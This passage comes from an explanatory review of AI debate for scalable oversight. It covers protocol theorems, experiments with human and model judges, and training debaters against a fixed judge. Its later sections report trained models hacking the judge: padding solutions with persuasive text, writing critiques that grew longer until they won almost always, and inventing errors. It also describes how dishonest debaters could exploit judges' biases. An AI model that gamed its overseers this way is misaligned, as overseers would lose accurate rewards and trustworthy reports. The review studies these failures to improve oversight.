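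The other half of the guarantee is that for every dishonest strategy of Alice's, some Bob can limit her reward without using much more computation than she does. How much more the bound allows depends heavily on $q$, the number of subclaims per round, because it contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 when $q$ is 2 and about a billion when $q$ is 10. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. It therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but training still has to find him.

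The theorem in the first preprint, which defined stability through conditional probabilities, was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found the error and fixed it with the definition above. The corrected version again models human judgement as an oracle that is always right about the small claims at the bottom.

### Third repair: refuse delicate arguments outright

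The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen later published a simpler protocol. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining these subanswers into an answer. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subanswers, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it until a person judges the last subclaim.

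One example concerns a statistical assumption in a social science paper. Suppose everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of 99 published papers, at least 50, correctly support it. Alice says that 66 do. If at most 49 actually do, she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob does not have to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17 in 66, or just over a quarter.

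Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers support the assumption. One false paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Other cases follow from the same subtraction:

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest that are false if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 60 | 11 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
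| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

To extend this beyond majority votes, Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of subanswers, and it is sensitive if changing all of them changes the conclusion. Bob gives each subanswer $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the overall total as small as he can:

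$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

Each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. The original calculation uses exact fractions, two thirds of the papers and an error of one sixth, which give 4. Bob then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subanswers form a sensitive block, since correcting them would change the conclusion. Their combined weight is at least 1 out of a total of $\rho$, so Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking one. The same $\rho$ measures stability in prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols handle the same problems.

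Each paper's correctness may itself need a debate. With $d$ levels, Bob has to pick a false subclaim at every level, and his chance of doing so is at least $1/\rho^d$. With three levels and $\rho = 4$, that is 1 in $4^3 = 64$. The full tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ claims at its lowest level. About 293 separate debates would catch a lying Alice at least once with 99% confidence, and a person would judge one small claim in each. The first repair would need only one human judgement, but Alice would have to write out the whole tree and Bob would have to read it.

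The number of debates needed to expect one catch still grows quickly with depth. Ten levels with $\rho = 4$ would take about a million. If Alice could get away with claims that rested on 50 papers out of 99, three levels would take 125,000.

### Every question, or most of them

Prover-estimator debate gives an average-case guarantee. If training succeeds, Alice answers correctly on all but a small fraction of questions drawn from the training distribution, but the errors could fall on any of those questions. A model that is right 99% of the time could still be wrong on the questions where errors do the most damage. The protocol of Li and colleagues gives a worst-case guarantee. For any question, running enough debates will expose a false answer with probability as close to 1 as desired.

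The two protocols also offer different guarantees of honesty. In the newer one, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither can do better by departing from it, whatever the other does. Bob follows the same sampling rule regardless of Alice's strategy. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other chooses the best reply. Alice commits first, and the strategy Bob needs to defeat her depends on hers, perhaps in a complicated way.

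Training would have to imitate that order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from an opponent who has caught up with her. A dominant strategy should be easier to train towards because it stays the best choice whatever the opponent does. Even so, if Alice loses only one debate in 64 when she lies, those losses provide little training signal. All three repairs have been proved as theorems but not yet tested on language models.

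### The lower bound

Could a cleverer protocol manage with fewer questions? Li and colleagues prove that it could not, as long as it treats human judgement as a black box. They make the checker's job as easy as possible. Bob is honest, he and the judge work as one, and they can see the entire tree of subclaims. If each step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the claims at the bottom are all different questions, then to be right with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ they must ask at least

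$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

questions about the bottom claims. For 95% reliability in the example with three levels, that is 58.

This is because, with fewer questions, there is always some set of bottom claims that Bob and the judge are unlikely to ask about, but that would change the final answer if they were all reversed. Bob and the judge would then usually give the same verdict whether those claims were true or false. The count includes both the questions that a person answers and those that Bob settles by predicting a person's answer. The first repair therefore does not break the bound, because its judge asks one question only after Bob has gone through every step.

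The bound matches what the protocol achieves, so further progress requires dropping an assumption. Li and colleagues single out the assumption that human judgement is a black box. The classical theorem that a single prover can convince a checker of anything in PSPACE depends on looking inside the computation. Doing the same with human judgement would require reading the code that implements it, which they consider implausible. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about judgement would help.

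*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) makes a different assumption and uses one AI system with no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, the method works if either the computation tolerates the corruption of a small fraction of the human answers, which is a special case of stability, or the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The second condition does more than treat the human as a black box, but there is no obvious reason to expect human verdicts on research papers to meet it.

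The oracle is also an idealisation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that these analyses treat human judgements as defining what is correct, while a real person can carry out a check wrongly. Every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose the person misjudges 2% of the bottom claims at random. An honest Alice would lose about 2% of her debates, and an Alice whose lies surface once in 64 debates would lose about 3.5%. One loss would therefore not show that Alice had lied, and telling the honest Alice from the dishonest one would take many more than 293 debates. Systematic errors would do more harm than random ones.

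### Which arguments are stable enough

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, up to a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be badly flawed without changing the majority. Mathematical proofs lack this stability because they need every step, so a proof with a thousand steps has a sensitivity of a thousand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical subclaims to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and use debate for the rest.

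Most practical arguments mix the two kinds. A ridership forecast for a transit plan can average over hundreds of stations and still be sound if a few counts are wrong, but the claim that the plan is feasible may require every bridge on the route to carry the trains. An argument also has to be stable at every level. If a majority of three independent derivations were enough to establish a physics result, the argument would be stable at the top level, but each derivation would still be a chain in which every step matters. The honest physics arguments from OpenAI looked like such chains, so the newer protocols would probably reject many of them unless the debaters found arguments with a different structure.

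The agreed rule for combining subanswers also needs scrutiny. Bob can test how sensitive a majority vote among papers is, but if journals rarely publish negative results, the majority may be wrong even when every paper is sound. The theorems assume that people can recognise a valid rule before the debate starts.

Claims about safety may be among the hardest to make stable. "This contract has no ruinous clause" and "this network has no way in for an attacker" are true only if every part of the contract or network is free of such flaws. Bob can refute such a claim in one move if he knows of a flaw. If neither debater knows of one, an honest Alice can still write out the whole case under the first repair, at great length, but the other two protocols would reject her argument unless she could find stable evidence for the same conclusion.

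## Whether judges pick the right side

An honest debater who finds the flaw in a false argument still has to make the judge see it. Researchers can test whether judges do by telling existing models to argue, showing a judge the transcript, and counting how often the judge reaches the correct verdict. Nobody has rewarded these models for winning debates, so the experiments measure how well judges handle ordinary arguments from debaters that haven't learned to exploit them.

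### Judges who could not see the text

A test of oversight needs debaters who can do something the judge can't. The early experiments mostly created this gap by hiding information from the judge. They used QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts.

In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one turn of debate nor two helped people answer such questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the text but not the judge. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, the usual baseline, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a similar advantage in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where language models argued about science-fiction stories. Making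 the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. People also judged better than language models under every protocol.

These judges mainly lacked text that a debater could quote to them. A future supervisor may have all the material and still not understand it. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues tested a case closer to this in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using problems in mathematics, code and logic that the judge could read in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

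### A critic the judge can check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. They had weaker models judge whether stronger models' solutions to 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 were right. In each puzzle, the solver infers the rule behind a few grids and applies it to a new one. The gap in ability could be large. On the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% working alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

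One debater, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it, and the other, the critic, chose whether to agree. The consultancy baseline had only the proposer, arguing for its own solution. This is fairer than the older kind of baseline, in which experimenters assign the consultant a side and so may force it to defend answers it would rate as wrong.

The measure was macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. For right solutions, let $TP$ be the number the judge approves, $FN$ the number the judge rejects, and $FP$ the number of wrong solutions the judge approves. Then

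$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for correct solutions and the F1 score for wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%, because the F1 score for wrong solutions is zero.

In the table, $p$ is the chance of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. The last column covers the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed and gives the share in which the judge did some checking of its own.

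| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | $p$ | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | below 0.001 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | below 0.01 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | below 0.01 | 100% → 100% |
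| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 0.23 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.93 | 67% → 53% |

In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was hardly better than the judge or slightly worse, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it. Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

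Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. This is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right solutions would be, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held or failed together in every pairing, so either one might explain the results, and the three successful pairings also involved the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

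The result is also less informative about debate as a contest than the title suggests. In the successful pairings, a judge who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94 to 99% of the time, and the rebuttals added nothing measurable. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap, so the benefit seems to come from independent criticism and not from having more to read. The critic had no incentive to mislead, and judges who saw its criticism scored within three points of the critic itself. The experiments show that a weak judge can make good use of a better-informed critic, but they don't test a critic that tries to mislead the judge.

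### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges can work through a program line by line, but on an unfamiliar factual question they usually have nothing to check the answers against and may already lean towards one side.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with mainstream or sceptical views on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and language models given human-like personas judged better than either people or models without personas. But most people had already heard a good deal about both topics, so these claims differ from the questions that scalable oversight is meant for.

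In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten lesser-known developments, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing, and wrote ten specific questions about each. Participants first said what they believed about the topic in general, such as whether reliable supersonic aircraft have ever existed. They then chose between two statements about a specific point, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research and gave up. About half began with the wrong general belief.

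Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds of up to 100 words each. Neither had access to a text that the judge couldn't see. The model's advantage over the judges was its knowledge and its skill at arguing. The judges were not experts and had agreed not to look anything up. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for a side the experimenters had assigned, and the judge could ask it questions.

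The study collected 507 human judgements over five experiments, but the main comparison rests on 172 of them:

| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 0.028 |

The consultant changed more minds than the debaters did, but about equally towards and away from the truth. It raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while their accuracy fell. Debate changed fewer minds, but about five in six of those changes were towards the truth.

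The 16-point rise probably overstates the effect. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, and with only 92 people, its final score of 57.6% is compatible with guessing. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of these 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That gain is smaller, but the final score is harder to attribute to luck.

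Among these 324, the people who began with the right general belief went from 65% correct to 70%, while those who began with the wrong one went from 28% to 44%. Debate helped the second group more, but most of them still chose the wrong side.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one point and then answered a question about a different point within the same topic. If the debate had corrected their general belief, they should have done better on the new question too. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but this was not clearly better than chance ($p = 1.0$ after correction for the number of tests).

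These questions are easier than real oversight questions, because anyone could settle most of them with a search and none requires a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts verify them. The experiment tests whether people can tell which of two confident speakers to believe about a simple fact, but not whether they could follow a debate about a flawed proof.

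### Language models in the judge's seat

Since models are likely to do much of the judging in practice, Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to language models:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
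| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, presumably because the answers were in their training data, so a debate could do little except lead them to wrong ones. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, scored below chance after reading both sides. Consultancy did not help either, lowering Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% ($p = 0.041$).

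To make the models more like mistaken people, the researchers also instructed them to hold a right or wrong general belief. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to about 50%. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% ($p$ below 0.001) and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9% ($p = 0.022$), while that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. When Claude Sonnet 4 held the wrong belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%.

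The second set of results is hard to interpret because the instructions told each model to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to give it up if the debate offered strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may only have given the first instruction more weight. The results without an assigned belief are easier to interpret, and they count against using a small model as a cheap substitute for a person.

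Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. This fits the hidden-text experiments and Elasky and colleagues' finding that the critic must know something the judge doesn't. The judge must also be able to use the information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' results had suggested that debate helps most in a middle range, where the judge is weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. The human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, because they were presumably the furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5 but gained more than most of the model judges did.

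### Letting the two sides agree

If a judge is too weak to decide between two experts, the experts could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from mediation. Two models start with different answers. At each turn, they look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

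The researchers compared disagreement resolution with debate on 620 graduate-level and harder questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and the judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. With no help, the judges were right 19.6% of the time. Debate, in which each expert had to stand by its first answer, raised their accuracy to 49.2%, about what picking between the two answers at random would give. Disagreement resolution raised it to 62.1%. It beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set, and eight of those differences were statistically reliable.

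A little algebra shows when this should happen. Suppose the experts end up agreeing on the right answer with probability $P_R$ and on the wrong one with probability $P_W$, and otherwise stay divided. Suppose also that the judge accepts whatever they agree on, and picks the right side of an open dispute with probability $q$. In a debate the dispute always stays open, so the judge is right with probability $q$. With disagreement resolution, the judge is right with probability

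$$P_R + q\,(1 - P_R - P_W),$$

which is larger than $q$ whenever

$$\frac{P_R}{P_R + P_W} > q.$$

The experts should decide for themselves if the answers they agree on are right more often than the judge's would be. A judge who can only guess has $q = 0.5$, and almost any competent pair of experts will beat that. As the judge improves, the advantage disappears. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strength for one pair of experts, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate when the judges were weakest, but about 3 points lower when they were stronger.

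The method helps weak judges by leaving them almost nothing to decide. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. A supervisor who always adopted the stronger expert's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were, but would need to know which expert was stronger. Judges who saw two independent sets of arguments, with no exchange between the experts, were right 57.0% of the time, so much of the gain over debate came from not having the experts argue against each other.

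Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are broadly honest, and they say that both methods are vulnerable if one expert is not. But debate is meant for supervisors who cannot assume this. When the two experts agree on a false answer, by mistake or on purpose, the judge hears no objection. Disagreement resolution looks like a good way for a weak supervisor to use models that are already trustworthy, so its requirements are closer to those of amplification than to those of debate.

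### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The individual judges in these experiments were often wrong. Whether this matters for training depends on how their errors are distributed.

Suppose each judge picks the honest side in a given debate with probability $p$, independently of the others. A majority of three is right with probability

$$p^2(3 - 2p).$$

If each judge independently has a probability $p$ of 60% of picking the right side, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Training also averages over many verdicts, so random errors do little harm.

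When $p$ is below one half, voting makes the result less reliable, as it did for the copies in Christiano's reliability scheme. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time. Voting therefore helps only on questions that each judge is more likely than not to get right. A judge who is right 80% of the time overall may be making random mistakes, which voting removes. But if the judge is reliably wrong about one kind of question that makes up a fifth of the total, adding similar judges won't help with those questions.

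There are good reasons to expect the second sort of error in people. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists individual prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots as ways for systematic error to enter a training signal. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have barely examined the human judgements on which training depends. Some of the likely distortions are familiar from psychology. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, they point out that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and that a number someone has just heard can pull their own estimate towards it. Suppose a debater opens by forecasting 90,000 passengers a day for a new tram line. Every judge who hears this may raise their estimate,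 and averaging the estimates will not remove the shift.

Debate makes even rare errors of this kind dangerous, because a dishonest debater can steer towards them, as Bob did with the mediocre resort. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make this argument in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). Carro and colleagues accept that their experiment can't address it, because their debaters had to defend whatever statement they were given. The accuracy figures above are all averages over questions that the researchers chose, so they don't measure how well judges do on questions that a dishonest debater would choose.

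### What a jury can repair

A jury helps when its members have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three judges is reliably wrong about a fifth of all questions and right about the rest. If all three are wrong about the same fifth, so is the majority. If the three fifths don't overlap, at least two judges are right about every question. A dishonest debater would then have to find a claim that misled two judges at once, each for a different reason. Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose diverse juries for roughly this purpose.

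Carro and colleagues tested the idea after the fact by putting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and taking each group's majority verdict. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after ($p = 0.028$). When votes were weighted by the voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (also $p = 0.028$). After the debate, the two rules differed by only two groups out of 72, too few to say that weighting is better.

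Some independent evidence supports using judges' confidence, though. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all readers. Developers could train only on confident verdicts.

Voting improved verdicts in groups where most members had started with the right general belief, but not in groups where most shared a misconception. After the debate, the majority was right 83% of the time in the 36 groups of the first kind and 42% of the time in the 36 of the second. Individual readers had scored 70% if they started with the right belief and 44% if they started with the wrong one. From those scores, the formula predicts that majorities in groups of three would be right about 79% and 41% of the time. The comparison is rough because some groups had members with different beliefs, but the results fit what averaging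 should do. If a developer recruited every juror from one like-minded population, voting would therefore be likely to help only if that population held the right belief.

Group discussion did not improve accuracy either. After the debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after.

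Juries of language models did worse. Carro and colleagues formed panels from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some copies the right belief and others the wrong one. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven copies did no better than three. Requiring a panel of three to reach a consensus lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% ($p = 0.022$), because the copies tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it was right. In panels that did not have to agree, a lone copy with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone copy with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

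Panels of seven models from different companies improved from 58.3% to 64.3% with discussion ($p = 0.006$). Each member also had its own invented persona, so the improvement may have come from the different models or from the different personas. The study did not test having different models vote without conferring, which is the arrangement that theory favours most.

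## What happens when debaters are trained against a judge

Debate training, unlike those experiments, uses the judge's verdict as the reward, so winning arguments become more common whether or not they are sound. Suppose one argument in a thousand relies on a trick that nearly always fools the judge. In a test with untrained debaters, the trick would barely affect the judge's measured accuracy. If each round of training multiplied the odds that an argument uses the trick by 1.5, those odds would grow about 3,300-fold in 20 rounds, and roughly three-quarters of all arguments would then use it. A judge's accuracy with untrained debaters is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy once the debaters have been trained.

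Debate is supposed to keep a debater from winning by tricking the judge, because the opponent has a reason to expose the trick. But the opponent is also trained against the judge and may find tricks of its own.

### An early result from self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small Llama model to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from both to see which left the judge more confident in the model's side, then trained the model to favor that speech. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on people's verdicts partly because the original agreed with an unopposed consultant 72% of the time.

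The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other saved versions of the model, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated existing transcripts. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debater. Training consultants in the same way made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. In an earlier attempt to train debaters, in 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic found no significant gain.

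After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant became more repetitive. Arnesen and colleagues then tested both with GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained against. The correlation between win rates under the training judge and GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultant had partly learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

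Refutation added little to the judges' accuracy. They were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having the evidence for both sides in one place. The experiment assigned each debater a side, so it could not test whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses to give.

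### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026 by training debaters against a judge they never updated. In their game, Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob critiques her solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both debaters and reasons privately before each turn. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. If a share $r$ of them favour Alice, her reward is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$.

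The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Working alone, the judge solves 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model being trained starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of training the judge is weaker than the model it supervises.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the model either with the judge but no critic, which is ordinary RLAIF, or with a reward for matching the true answer. Except in that last setup, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

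| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate's gain of about two percentage points is 45% of the gap between the other two methods:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45.$$

This percentage is quite uncertain because it rests on three runs with the judge alone, four debate runs with slightly different settings, and one run on true answers. If the peak for true answers were 75.9%, the lower limit of its 95% interval, the same gain would close about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

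### Why holding the peak matters more than its height

Only someone with the true answers can tell when accuracy has peaked. A developer training a model to do open-ended research would see the judge's scores, which can keep rising after the model's accuracy has started to fall.

To follow the judge through training, Kenton and colleagues measured the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance. Write $TN$ for the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, keep the other symbols from the F1 score, and let each $N$ count the solutions of the kind named beside it. The coefficient is then

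$$\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{N_{\text{right}}\, N_{\text{wrong}}\, N_{\text{approved}}\, N_{\text{rejected}}}}.$$

Suppose Alice solves 70 problems out of 100, and the judge approves 60 of her right solutions and 6 of her wrong ones. Her average reward is 0.66 and the coefficient is 0.64. After more training, she still solves 70, but the judge approves 69 of her right solutions and 24 of her wrong ones. Her average reward rises to 0.93, while the coefficient falls to 0.33.

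The runs without a critic had similar results, except that Alice's accuracy also fell. She learned to add text that influenced the verdict without helping to solve the problem. One such behaviour appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had changed the judge.

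With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer who cannot see the peak has to guess when to stop training, and with debate, stopping late lowers accuracy only slightly.

Slower training may explain some of the stability. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. A run without a critic might also have taken longer to exploit the judge at that pace. But slow training alone would not obviously produce a higher peak.

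The experiment also suggests why exploiting a judge is easy to learn. The model's reward was much higher on training problems than on unseen ones when it trained on true answers, but only slightly higher when it trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a model could learn a habit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool and use it everywhere.

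### Keeping the critic in check

Debate worked in this experiment only because the researchers limited what Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in their own post about the work that accuracy then collapsed.

Alice can learn only from differences in reward. If her right solutions win 20% of the verdicts and her wrong ones 10%, training still favours the right ones, even though the judge is usually mistaken about them. If Bob wins every time, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so Alice can't learn to prefer the right ones.

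The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and all three kept the game balanced. They think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. One drawback of the limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Bob has two advantages. He sees Alice's solution before he writes, so he can adapt to it, while she has to prepare for any critique. His reward also depends only on persuading the judge that she is wrong. In some runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and in others to present the strongest evidence against every solution, but he learned the same behaviour in both. He often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, and by the end of training he rarely conceded.

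The researchers accept this because they would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a lawyer who has to argue a case whatever the facts are. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both debaters would do best by telling the truth, but in this game an honest Bob loses whenever Alice is right.

The reward could also override instructions to mislead. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to a similar peak, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since a tendency to mislead acquired through training might be harder to correct.

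### Whether self-play settles down

In self-play, a constant win rate doesn't show that learning has stopped, because both sides may be improving at the same pace. They may also be cycling through the same strategies, like rock-paper-scissors players who keep switching to whatever beats the opponent's latest habit.

Kenton and colleagues tested versions of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob improved for roughly the first 25% of training and Alice for about the first 40%, when her accuracy also levelled off. They saw no clear sign of the players cycling between strategies. They do not know why accuracy stopped short of the level the model reached with true answers.

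### Weaker judges and stubborn judges

The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice exploited this judge very quickly. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to his critique helped more, bringing her accuracy nearly to the level of ordinary debate with the original judge. With the original judge, the reply made no difference.

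This tentatively supports the idea that more debate can make up for a weaker judge. However, the arguments were poor. Bob often invented errors, and Alice answered with emphatic language and accusations. Her solutions still improved, but the debates would often have misled someone reading them to learn about the problem.

Another experiment tested whether Bob could persuade the judge of something he knew. The researchers fixed Alice's solutions and trained only Bob, this time using the true answers. When they rewarded him for classifying solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do this well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its first opinion.

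That result matters for debate's central claim, because an honest debater must be able to show the judge what it knows. Here the obstacle was apparently the judge, not the critic's knowledge. The training setup may have made the task unnecessarily hard, since Bob had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

All of these tests used mathematics with answers that a program could check. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble detecting persuasive but unsound arguments on questions without a clear answer. Even in mathematics, they scored only the final answer. Alice could make a mistake and still reach the right number, so if Bob exposed a mistake, the judge still would not know whether to approve her answer. The judge would have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

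### An experiment in which the judge got worse

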